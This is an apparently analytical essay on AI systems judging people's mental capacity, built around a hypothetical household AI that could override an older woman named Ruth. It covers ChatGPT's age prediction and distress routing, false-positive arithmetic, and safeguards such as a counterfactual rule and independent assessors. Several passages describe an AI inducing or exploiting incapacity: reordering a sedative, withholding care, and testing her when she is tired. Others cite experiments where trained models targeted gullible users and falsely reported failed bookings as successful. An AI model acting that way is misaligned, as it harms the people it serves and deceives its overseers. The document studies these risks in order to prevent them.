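OpenAI began rolling out age prediction to ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the account's age, the times of day when the person is active, patterns of use over time, and the person's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics people talk about.

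The prediction can contradict the date of birth a user has given. It can also change, so OpenAI may move an adult's account from the adult version to ChatGPT for Teens, which restricts material such as graphic violence and sexual role play. She can then send a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, a company that checks ages for OpenAI. Once Persona confirms that she is an adult, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops predicting her age.

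This is a status rule in which the system has to infer who belongs to the group. When the system is unsure, OpenAI defaults to what it calls the safer experience. An adult whose habits resemble a younger person's must therefore prove her age, even though the law normally presumes that an adult can decide for herself.

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* repeats the figure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, ChatGPT has about 100 million users under 18 each week. If the rate applied to all of them, the system would treat about 12 million minors as adults.

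OpenAI does not appear to have published how often ChatGPT mistakes adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adult subscribers who were placed in the teen version, but complaints can't be used to calculate a rate because nobody knows how many misclassified adults never complained.

The missing error rate for adults matters a lot. A service with a billion users, 100 million of them minors, might correctly identify 88% of the minors. If it misclassified 1% of the adults, nine million adults would get the teen version, and about 91% of the people in that version would be minors. If it misclassified 5%, 45 million adults would get the teen version, and the share of minors in it would fall to 66%. Most people placed in the teen version would be minors in both cases, because minors are fairly common among the service's users, but millions of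 adults would still have to prove their age.

People whose age is misjudged can at least prove it with a passport, but no document shows that Ruth can weigh up a change of home. If a household AI presumed incapacity whenever it was unsure, she would have to pass a test to rebut the presumption, and the AI might mark that test itself. Some users quoted by TechRadar objected to sending a selfie, and one threatened to cancel instead. A capable person could likewise refuse to take a capacity test, and an AI that presumed incapacity when unsure would go on treating her as incapable.

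### Detecting distress and switching models

OpenAI can change how ChatGPT checks messages for distress without users knowing where the threshold lies. In August 2025, in *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards had sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because a classifier, a program that sorts messages by risk, had underestimated how serious a message was. OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds so that protections would take effect when they should.

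A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that conversations showing signs of acute distress would go to a reasoning model, which spends longer on an answer, even if the user had picked a different model. By late September the trigger was broader. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described it as "sensitive and emotional topics" in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). He said the system switched models one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked.

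ChatGPT did not tell users it had switched models unless they asked, according to The Decoder, which also cites one user's technical analysis suggesting that harmless personal messages often triggered the switch. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn the feature off at the time.

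When OpenAI held a public question session about its GPT-5.1 model, many users complained about this switching. The Decoder reports that people said it was triggered by venting about work or by fictional violence in a Dungeons & Dragons game. Some asked for a way to opt out, and one accused the company of discriminating against mentally ill and neurodivergent users. These were unusually keen users, so their complaints do not show how often the system misfired. The discrimination charge is still worth taking seriously, because a detector that learns the usual signs of distress will tend to flag people whose ordinary writing resembles them.

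The system also misses cases. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, set up four ChatGPT accounts as 13-year-olds in different countries and linked each to a parent's account. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026), the Irish parent received two alerts, the British parent one, and the American and Canadian parents none. All three alerts concerned suicide and self-harm, although the researchers had also tested conversations about eating disorders and drugs. Four accounts are too few to estimate an error rate.

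OpenAI has changed the arrangement several times since. By October 2025 it was sending many of these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, as OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) explains. It later removed automatic switching for people on the free and $5 plans. This also ended the distress routing for them, so the treatment of a distressed user now depended partly on what she paid. A source cited by The Decoder said that slow answers had been reducing daily use. OpenAI justified the change by saying that the new default model did better on safety tests.

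In May 2026 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's detection of serious risk across separate conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that are kept for a limited time. On the current default model, safe responses in difficult suicide and self-harm tests improved by 39%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 on average for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes. A mistake in a note can affect how ChatGPT reads an innocent message in a later conversation. If a household AI kept similar notes to decide about Ruth's capacity, they could accumulate into evidence that she has never seen.

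### Ten million false flags

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a footnote, OpenAI warns that finding a useful share of such rare cases requires accepting some false positives.

Suppose a service has a billion weekly users, 0.15% of whom show signs of suicidal intent, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. The detector will flag 1.35 million people correctly and about 10 million wrongly. Only 12% of its flags will be right, even though it classifies nearly 99% of users correctly.

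If the 10 million people see a helpline number they don't need, the harm is small. But if the service were checking capacity and wrongly found that 1% of capable users lacked it, refusals would no longer protect about 10 million people, assuming nearly all users had capacity. A doctor who assesses 200 capable patients a year and gets 5% of them wrong makes ten false findings, so it would take a million such doctors to make as many as the software.

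Repeated testing would increase the total, as it would for Ruth. With ten independent checks per person a year, about 96 million people would receive at least one false finding.

### Rules that tell a model to act on weak signs

OpenAI publishes rules for its models' behaviour in the Model Spec. Under the October 2025 revision, as OpenAI summarises it, models should pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide or self-harm risk, respond with care to possible delusion or mania, and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress. Under these rules and the default for uncertain ages, ChatGPT takes precautions on limited evidence.

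That is sensible when the precaution is mild. If failing to show someone a helpline number they need is 99 times as bad as showing one they don't need, then under the earlier formula for overriding, the system should show the number once the probability that the person needs it exceeds 1%. A detector whose flags are right 12% of the time easily meets that threshold.

The same flag can't justify moving Ruth. If wrongly moving her would be as bad as wrongly leaving her at home, the AI would need a probability above 50% and evidence about her capacity for this decision, which a sign of distress does not provide. A designer who connected an existing distress detector to a capacity rule would be using a threshold chosen for a much less serious action.

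The rule about ungrounded beliefs makes sense for a man who believes that passing aircraft are stealing his thoughts, but an AI checking capacity could also use it to dismiss Ruth's confidence in her handrail as ungrounded.

### Software that listens to reasons

None of these systems asks a person to explain a decision, as a functional test would. *Testamentary capacity assessment in dementia using artificial intelligence* (Economou and Kontos, 2023) outlines software that would do this for people making wills, as a way to advise a human expert. It would ask a person what a will does and what she owns, then why she is leaving things to the people she has named. It would analyse her answers for faults in language and logic and explain its conclusions to the expert.

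This is closer to a proper capacity assessment than ChatGPT's predictions of age or distress. But one proposed check is whether the person's decisions fit her relationship to the beneficiaries. If a woman leaves her house to the neighbour who nursed her and nothing to her son, the software might mark the will as faulty for that reason alone, which would bring back the outcome approach.

The design also fails for people with language disorders. A stroke can leave a woman unable to find words although she knows exactly who should have her house. Economou and Kontos accept that her condition would invalidate the method, so the software would first have to recognise the disorder and exclude her answers. To build the system, engineers would also need explanations from people with differing capacity, each labelled with an expert's judgment, and the experts' disagreements would carry over into those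 labels.

MacIntyre and colleagues imagine software that uses much more information, including medical records, tone of voice, facial expressions and private messages. They suggest it could sort patients by risk and help assessors tell whether someone has a cognitive problem or has not been given enough information. It could also warn a psychiatrist that in most similar cases an assessment had changed nothing, so the hospital might not need to do one.

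That last use has an advantage for a designer who distrusts the software. If the software can only advise against an assessment, it may cause doctors to miss incapacity, but it can't by itself produce a false finding of incapacity. If it can start an assessment, or raise a patient's risk score before one, it can push the result toward incapacity, which would serve a welfare-maximising AI's objective.

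More data would also make bias harder to find. MacIntyre and colleagues cite a study in which AI models identified patients' self-reported race from degraded medical images, often when experts could not. Removing race from a capacity model's inputs would therefore not guarantee that race had no effect on its output, and a doctor reading that output might have no way to tell. MacIntyre and colleagues add that some patients may not want AI involved in assessing them at all.

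### From a flag to an override

Existing systems do much less in response to a flag than Ruth's AI could. Age prediction restricts what a user can see. The emergency model is meant to send a clinician to the bedside. OpenAI says that when ChatGPT detects possible serious self-harm by a teenager, trained reviewers are involved before the company notifies a parent. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that can alert someone close to the user. A mistaken flag in any of these systems can be embarrassing or intrusive, but the person can still refuse an operation and decide where to live.

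Model switching comes a little closer to the loophole, because it overrides the user's choice of model for her own good, based on a classification she may not know about. But she loses only one answer from the model she prefers, and the system has no plan for her life that a finding of distress would help it carry out.

Suppose a household AI followed such a plan. It predicts a memory problem from the hours Ruth keeps, much as age prediction uses a user's hours to infer youth. It also stores notes about her worse days and defaults to protecting her when it is unsure. OpenAI already uses a feature like each of these for milder purposes. If the designers let the result count as a finding of incapacity, the AI can use its authority to sign contracts and commit Ruth to the supported housing she refused.

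## When the AI causes or exploits the incapacity it relies on

A capacity check could measure Ruth's abilities perfectly and still fail to protect her if the AI is the reason they are low. Suppose the household AI reorders an old sedative, Ruth spends a fortnight unable to think clearly, and an honest assessor finds that she can't weigh up whether to move home. The finding is accurate, and the AI is now allowed to move her because of something it did. This is induced incapacity, meaning incapacity that the AI caused, worsened or failed to relieve when it could have.

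### How an AI could bring it about

A drug is the crudest way to cause incapacity, but distress can also work. The AI could send Ruth three warnings about falls in one morning, rearrange her week at short notice, or correct her on small things until she stops trusting her memory. Each has an innocent explanation, and a well-meaning carer might do any of them once.

Dependence takes years to develop. If the AI pays every bill and books every repair, Ruth may find at 75 that she can't say what it costs to heat her house or who would mend the roof, which she needs to know to decide whether to stay. Krook argues that people who hand their decisions to an AI will lose the skill of making them, even if the AI always acts in their interests. Not every lost skill matters, though. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) don't count it as disempowering to lose the ability to navigate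 by the stars while gaining satellite navigation. And under the 2005 act Ruth only has to understand the information once somebody has explained it simply, so a lost skill amounts to incapacity only if an explanation doesn't restore her understanding or nobody gives her one.

Withholding help leaves the fewest traces, because there is no harmful act for the AI's log to record. The AI might not replace the batteries in Ruth's hearing aids. It might wait a week to see whether a urinary infection clears up on its own, although such infections can make older people delirious.

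The AI can also exploit a weakness it did not create by assessing Ruth at her worst moment, such as late at night or the day after a funeral. Like repeated testing, this can lead to a finding of incapacity against someone who is usually capable.

Some simple arithmetic shows when inducing incapacity pays. If overriding someone is worth G to the AI, an action has probability p of producing the incapacity, and the action costs c, the expected gain is

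p × G − c.

Suppose an override is worth 10 units, and the AI has a 60% chance of producing the incapacity at a loss of 3 units. The expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 3 units, so a maximiser goes ahead, as it would at any probability above 30%. The loss should include the harm to the person, and an AI that gave two weeks of confusion enough weight to push the loss above 6 would refuse. But the AI may lose nothing by withholding help. If ignoring the hearing aids has only a 20% chance of leading to a finding of incapacity, and the AI doesn't count Ruth's frustration, its expected gain is still 2 units.

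An AI can learn to cause or exploit incapacity without planning to, or even representing incapacity. Suppose engineers train a household AI on welfare scores from thousands of homes, and some copies happen to raise housing in the evening. Residents fail the capacity check more often then, so 10% of evening conversations end in a move, compared with 4% of morning ones. If each move scores 15 units, evening conversations average 1.5 and morning ones 0.6, so training will favour evenings. An engineer who searched the system for a plan to catch people when they were tired might find only a tendency to raise housing in the evening.

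### What causal diagrams add

Designers rarely have the numbers this arithmetic needs, but Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, offer a test that needs only a diagram of what causes what. The diagram contains the agent's decision, the things the agent can affect, and the utility it maximises, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over something if controlling it is a means of changing the agent's utility. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through that thing, to the utility.

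For Ruth, the chain runs:

*how the AI treats Ruth → Ruth's ability → finding on capacity → permission to move her → welfare score.*

So the diagram allows an incentive to control Ruth's ability. It would probably do so even without an exception for incapacity, because being able to think clearly is good for Ruth and should raise her welfare score directly, which gives the AI a reason to protect her ability. The exception adds a second chain, along which a lower ability can raise the score. The diagram can't show which chain is stronger because, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, their method doesn't measure the strength of incentives.

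Asking Ruth at her worst moment does not fit this pattern, since the AI doesn't control how tired she is. It fits another of Everitt and colleagues' concepts, the response incentive, which exists when every optimal policy reacts to some feature of the world. If Ruth's tiredness lowers her test results, and the AI can see that she is tired and choose when to test her, the best policy for a welfare-maximising AI may depend on her tiredness. Designers can remove this incentive by having somebody else fix the time in advance, though that would not address the sedative.

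In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to remove the control incentive during training. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. Their agent scores each action as though the delicate part had developed as it would have under a default action, so the agent gains nothing by changing that part.

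In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 but a person is standing on it, and the long path is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The modified agent values the short path as if the person were still in the way, which makes it worth nothing, so it takes the long path. If engineers treated Ruth's capacity as the delicate part, the AI would score the sedative as if she had stayed clear-headed and her refusal still stood, so it would gain nothing by sedating her.

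The method does much less about incapacity that the AI merely exploits or fails to relieve. If the person falls into the river by accident, the modified agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, but it means that a household AI of this kind would exploit an infection it hadn't caused. The method also depends heavily on the choice of default. If the default is to do nothing, Ruth's infection would go untreated anyway, so by this measure an AI that ignores it hasn't changed her capacity. The default therefore has to be what a reasonably attentive carer would do.

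Removing the incentive also doesn't stop accidental harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated recommendation system, where users grow more interested in whatever they are shown. The modified systems were about as accurate as ordinary ones and changed users' preferences more slowly, but preferences still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were random. Similarly, an AI that pays Ruth's bills purely to be helpful may still leave her unable to manage money.

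### When the AI can change what counts as good for her

Ruth's contentment after the move would not show that the AI had been right. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study agents that can change the standard by which people judge them. In their model, a person's "cognitive state" includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates what the agent does.

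One of their examples concerns Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Bob rates being shown this material at −100 before he changes and at +100 each time afterwards. If the AI maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at each step, converting him breaks even after two steps and is 100 ahead after three. Its best policy over any period longer than two steps is therefore to convert Bob, who really is satisfied at the end.

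The same could happen to Ruth. If sedation makes her placid as well as muddled, it lowers the ability that protects her refusal and raises the ratings that later justify overriding that refusal. A shorter planning period would save Bob, but Carroll and colleagues show that this does not always work. An agent that looks only one step ahead can still use clickbait, which pleases people now but reduces their trust later.

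"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives for an AI that can change the preferences it is meant to satisfy. They include satisfying a person's initial preferences, her final ones, or those she would have had without the AI. Each objective either leaves the AI some incentive to influence her in unwanted ways or is so cautious that the AI may have to do nothing. The strictest lets the AI act only in ways that every version of the person it could bring about would consider at least as good as inaction. This could rule out any important decision for Ruth, because Ruth now and Ruth settled in supported housing might never agree on one. Since none of these objectives solves the problem, designers also need a rule about which findings of incapacity the AI may use.

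### Evidence for the components

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can teach a model to pick out susceptible people. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model its developer had already trained to be safe, and trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. Some users, whose background notes described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging them.

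Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change. The result held even when the notes didn't label these users as gullible.

The usual remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the behaviour. In another setting, a booking assistant learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training, the assistant stopped lying and instead talked users out of travelling. Penalising obvious methods of inducing incapacity might likewise lead to subtler ones.

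Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes by misreading the situation. The written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but a reviewer who read such a log in Ruth's house would find kind intentions stated repeatedly.

These experiments are two years old, used small models and involved no real users. The model also exploited existing weaknesses and did not create any. Sharma and colleagues later studied real use, analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They used Claude models to screen and rate the conversations. On a test set, over 95% of the ratings fell within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

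Researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. About 1,100 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. About 720 (0.048%) showed signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and the true figure is probably higher because people don't always come back to report what happened. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Potential for harm was more common among more vulnerable or dependent users, though people in trouble may simply bring riskier subjects to a chatbot.

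Some of the conversations are directly relevant to the four abilities. In one group, Claude told users over dozens of exchanges that they were the targets of surveillance or organised stalking, sometimes by relatives or colleagues, and treated coincidences as proof. Claude mostly agreed with suspicions users already had, and the users built on each confirmation. A man who came to believe this way that his daughter was spying on him might fail a test of appreciation when deciding whether to accept her help. If the AI then judged him incapable, it would be relying on a belief it had strengthened.

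Other users asked Claude for permission to make basic decisions and told it that it knew better than they did. Some sent romantic messages exactly as it had scripted them. A few regretted messages it had drafted, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues caution that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself, and that they measured what happened to people in these conversations, not whether people's abilities declined. A week of transcripts also can't show what the same people would have been like without Claude.

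The study suggests that the incentive Williams and colleagues simulated also exists in real use. In feedback that Claude users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. These conversations also became more common in that feedback over the year, though the study could not determine why.

The evidence on loss of skill is weaker. Krook predicts it from an argument about what people will do once AI decides better than they can. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI can leave people with the appearance of choosing while weakening their ability to form and revise their own aims. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong whose chatbot praised his poems for months, told him it had negotiated a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan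 advance, and sent him to a meeting that never took place. He eventually realised that the chatbot had invented the contract. Neither Krook nor Ji measures whether people who use AI become worse at making decisions alone.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports a case that shows how a chatbot might keep a person from getting help. A 29-year-old woman who died by suicide in 2025 had confided in ChatGPT for months, leaving a record of nearly 1,800 pages. Her parents, best friend and therapist did not know how ill she was. ChatGPT had suggested a crisis line. Her mother believes that the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people, though nobody can know what she would have done without it. The case involved no capacity finding or override, but it is relevant because a person whose only confidant is an AI has nobody else to notice that she is getting worse.

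There appears to be no documented case of an AI system making someone incapable in order to override them. This is only mildly reassuring, because hardly any systems have the authority to override people and could gain from doing this. But there is evidence that training can teach a model to target susceptible people, and that real conversations sometimes strengthen false beliefs and coincide with dependence. Nobody seems to have tested a model that must judge someone incapable before it can achieve its training objective.

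### Undue influence, sedation and the EU AI Act

English courts have long used the doctrine of undue influence against people who gain from their power over someone who trusts them. A court can set aside a gift or contract even if the person who made it had capacity. If she placed trust and confidence in the other party, and the transaction calls for an explanation, the court may infer undue influence unless that party shows she decided freely. Evidence that she had independent advice often helps to show this. The House of Lords restated these principles in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001).

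Undue influence does not require a bad motive. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman gave most of her property to a religious sisterhood whose rules required obedience to the superior. The Court of Appeal accepted that undue influence had affected the gifts, although the superior had not acted selfishly. The woman lost only because she had waited years to claim. A well-meaning household AI is in a similar position to the superior. As with the superior, it would be sensible to put the burden of proof on the AI because it has the influence and the records.

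But an AI could use the idea of undue influence against Ruth. In *Re T* (1992), the Court of Appeal held that a woman's refusal of a blood transfusion did not bind her doctors, partly because her mother had put pressure on her. Ruth's AI could likewise claim that her neighbours, who would miss her, had talked her into staying. The designers should therefore allow the argument only as a protection against the AI's own influence, and leave suspicions about other people to someone outside the house.

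Nursing home rules offer a closer parallel to the sedative case. American federal rules give residents the right to be free from drugs that are used to restrain them for discipline or staff convenience and aren't needed to treat a medical symptom. A home that sedated a man because he kept asking to leave, and then cited his drowsiness as proof that he couldn't decide to leave, would be relying on its own violation of that right. But the rule depends on the purpose of the drug, and a trained AI may have no identifiable purpose, so it is easier to ask whether Ruth had a current medical need for the sedative.

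Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, deals with this difficulty by covering effects as well as aims. It bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if the objective or effect is to materially distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An AI that used an old man's confusion to make him sign away his house would probably be banned.

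The ban fits Ruth's case less well. Her confusion comes from a sedative, not from her age. The AI would argue that supported housing benefits her and so causes no significant harm. An AI that overrides her also doesn't need to distort her behaviour, because it signs the contract itself. Article 5(1)(a), on manipulative and deceptive techniques, covers systems that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, but it too requires that the person then makes a decision she would not otherwise have made. A designer therefore can't assume that complying with Article 5 will prevent a system from inducing incapacity.

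### A counterfactual rule

A better safeguard is to bar the AI from relying on a finding of incapacity if the person would have had capacity without the AI's influence. Carroll and colleagues define influence similarly, by comparing how a person changes when the AI acts with how she would have changed if it had done nothing.

Suppose a person needs an ability score of at least 0.60 to decide about housing. Ruth scored 0.80 when the AI arrived and now scores 0.55, so she lacks capacity. Similar people who began at 0.80 but had no such AI now average 0.78, so ageing explains about 0.02 of her decline and the AI probably caused the other 0.23. Without the AI she would very likely have passed, so the finding that she lacks capacity does not count. This holds whether the AI sedated her or gave her too much help for five years, and nobody has to prove that it intended the decline.

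The rule needs a second comparison to deal with withheld help. If Ruth lived alone without an AI, perhaps nobody would notice her infection either, and her ability would be just as low. So the finding of incapacity should also fail if she would have had capacity with the help that a reasonably attentive carer in the AI's position would have given. This extends the 2005 act's requirement that all practicable steps be taken to help someone before treating them as unable to decide. In the table, Ruth's measured ability is 0.55 each time and the bar is 0.60.

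| Why Ruth scores 0.55 | Estimate without the AI's influence | Estimate with reasonable help | Can the AI rely on the finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI reordered a sedative | 0.78 | 0.78 | No |
| The AI chose to ask her at eleven at night | 0.78 | 0.78 | No |
| The AI left an infection untreated | 0.55 | 0.76 | No |
| She had a severe stroke, and the AI called an ambulance at once | 0.54 | 0.57 | Yes |

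The hard part is estimating how Ruth's ability would have changed without the AI. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate this kind of default, and each has an equivalent here. The simplest is to assume Ruth's ability stayed at the last value recorded before the AI arrived. That is hard to manipulate, but after ten years it would void an accurate finding of incapacity for someone whose dementia had progressed on its own. Another is to assume a typical rate of decline for people like her. The best, if the data exist, is to estimate what would have happened under a different policy, such as ordinary care from a person.

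Farquhar and colleagues require that the estimate not depend on the agent's own action, so in practice the AI can't choose the comparison group. If it could, it might compare Ruth with frailer people who average 0.58, and the finding would stand. They also note that when such effects unfold over several steps, experiments cannot in general identify them without further assumptions. A company could get a fair comparison by randomly choosing which applicants get the AI at once and which get it a year later. The company needs to collect this evidence early, because once nearly everyone has such an AI, there will be too few people without one to compare them with.

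An average also leaves doubt about any individual. If the abilities of people like Ruth are normally distributed around 0.78, about 96% of them would pass a bar of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and about 82% would with a standard deviation of 0.20. Ruth would probably have had capacity in either case. In closer cases the result depends on who bears the burden of proof, and the law of undue influence suggests placing it on the party with the influence. The AI could then use a finding of incapacity only if the evidence showed that the person would probably have fallen below the bar without its influence.

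The rule must work in only one direction. Suppose another user scores 0.65 because his AI reads documents aloud and reminds him what he has already considered, but would score 0.50 without that help. He has capacity, just as a man who needs glasses to read a contract can still sign it. If the AI could subtract the effect of its own help from the score, it could find incapacity in the people it had helped most.

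### If she needs help now

The obvious objection is that the rule leaves Ruth unprotected and wrongs her a second time by pretending she can decide. Whatever the cause, she scores 0.55 today and may be about to sign something or refuse treatment she needs.

But the rule leaves open whether Ruth has capacity. It only bars the AI from using her incapacity and passes the decision to someone else. That person should first try to reverse the incapacity by stopping the sedative and, if the decision can wait, giving her time to recover. If Ruth recovers, she decides. If she doesn't, or if there is no time, that person may find that she lacks capacity and choose for her. In an emergency the AI can still call an ambulance, which keeps her options open.

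Some people will be worse off if an AI isn't allowed to decide for those it has made dependent. A man in this position may wait days for a stranger to make a decision that the AI could have made well in a minute. The company that supplies the AI should pay for someone to be available, to shorten such delays. Letting the AI decide would be quicker, but it would also reward the behaviour that made him dependent.

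Passing the decision to someone else reduces that reward but does not always remove it. In the earlier example, the AI gave up 3 units of value for a 60% chance of producing incapacity, which would allow an override worth 10. If the other person would approve the override half the time, the expected gain is 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 0. If she would approve it 80% of the time, perhaps because she usually follows the AI's recommendation, the expected gain is still 1.8.

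Designers can remove the rest during training by scoring the outcome as if Ruth had kept her capacity and her refusal had stood, as Farquhar and colleagues' method would. The AI then gains nothing from the move, whoever approves it, and still loses 3 by making it. This scoring depends on the same estimate of what Ruth would have been like without the AI, so if the estimate is wrong, neither the training nor the rule will protect her.

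## Deciding who makes the finding and who can challenge it

A rule against relying on induced incapacity works only if somebody other than the AI applies it. Somebody else also needs to make the finding of incapacity, because an AI that expects to gain by moving Ruth has a stake in whether her refusal counts. Designers can let the AI decide alone, have a human approve its findings, use an independent assessor who never sees its recommendation, or send the matter to a court.

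| Who decides | What this prevents | What it leaves open | Delay and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | Delay when minutes matter | Every route to a false finding | Seconds, at almost no cost |
| The AI, with human approval | Findings odd enough for a reviewer to notice | Plausible false findings, if reviewers defer | Minutes of a reviewer's time |
| An independent assessor | The AI's forecast influencing the finding | Mistakes that the AI and the assessor share | Perhaps half a day's work, but months if there is a queue |
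| A court | Findings that nobody has tested or argued against | Cases that nobody brings | Months, and often over £10,000 |

Suppose the AI wrongly finds incapacity in 5% of the capable people it assesses, or 500 in every 10,000. If a human reviewer approves 90% of those findings, 450 people are still wrongly found to lack capacity. If instead the AI may override someone only when an independent assessor with the same 5% error rate also finds incapacity, the number falls to 25.

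The figure of 25 assumes that the two make unrelated mistakes. If each makes false findings at a rate f, and their errors have a correlation of r, both go wrong with probability

f² + r × f × (1 − f).

With f at 5% and r at 0.3, this is about 1.7%, or 168 people. Errors become correlated when, for example, Ruth isn't wearing her hearing aids for either assessment, or the human relies on the AI's summary of what she said.

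So the assessor should know what Ruth has to decide and what her options are, but not what the AI predicts or recommends. Someone else should choose the assessor, and the AI shouldn't be able to ask for another one because the first found that Ruth has capacity. If the AI refers only people who refuse its proposals, the assessor can infer its recommendation from the referral. It should refer everyone who shows the same warning signs, including people who agreed.

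The emergency rule for people in acute distress already lets the AI call an ambulance while it waits for an assessor, and calling one leaves the decision open. Waiting would be dangerous in an emergency if the AI could do nothing in the meantime.

Human systems often let the same person assess capacity and act on the finding, as section 5 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 does for doctors. This is easier to accept from a doctor than from an AI. A doctor usually gains little from overriding a particular patient, and her colleagues may disagree with her, whereas an AI would apply the same skewed judgment in every home where it is used.

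### Why human approval can fail

Experiments in medicine suggest that reviewers often accept wrong advice from a machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the most experienced were correct about 45% of the time and the least experienced about 20%.

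If reviewers approved false findings of incapacity as often as these radiologists made mistakes, between 55% and 80% of the AI's errors would get through, and a 5% error rate would fall only to between 2.7% and 4%. The comparison is rough, since radiologists also make mistakes when they are given no suggestion. But a capacity reviewer has a harder job in one respect, because the radiologists could see the whole mammogram, while Ruth's reviewer would see a record that the AI had compiled.

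Explaining a model's predictions may do little to protect people from its errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate without help, and about 11 percentage points less accurate when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Images showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly reduce this drop in accuracy.

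Training doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a small trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Those who received language-model advice containing deliberate errors scored about 73%, against 85% for those whose advice had none.

A reviewer could be more useful if she interviewed Ruth and recorded her own conclusion before seeing the AI's. She would then be an independent assessor, with the drawbacks that involves.

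### Presumption and burden of proof

The presumption of capacity determines what happens when nobody has proved that a person lacks capacity. If the assessor is ill, the evidence is evenly balanced or a deadline passes, Ruth stays at home. An AI that could go ahead after ten days without a reply would in effect be presuming incapacity.

Whoever says that Ruth lacks capacity must also prove it. English courts require proof that incapacity is more likely than not. Most American states require "clear and convincing" evidence before a court appoints a guardian, which lawyers often put at around 75%. One assessor's opinion may not meet either standard. According to the figures in Sessums and Zembrzuska's review, a clinician's finding of incapacity multiplies the odds of incapacity by 7.9. The table shows the resulting probabilities, assuming the assessors' errors are independent.

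| Starting probability | After one finding | After two findings |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8%, as among healthy older people | 19% | 64% |
| 26%, as among medical inpatients | 74% | 96% |

If there was no particular reason to doubt Ruth's capacity, even two findings would not meet the American standard. The AI therefore has to show good grounds for the assessment as well as its result.

In practice, professionals have applied the presumption badly in both directions. Bartlett, specialist adviser to the House of Lords committee that reviewed the Mental Capacity Act 2005, reports in *Good Act, Poor Implementation* (2014) that perceived risk or an unusual event, such as the person becoming violent, seemed to trigger assessments. He adds that assessors often lacked expertise in the person's condition or had little to do with that person's care. The committee also concluded that professionals did not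 always presume capacity when they should have, and that their assessments were often poor (reproduced in Mental Capacity Law and Policy, *The House of Lords Report 2*).

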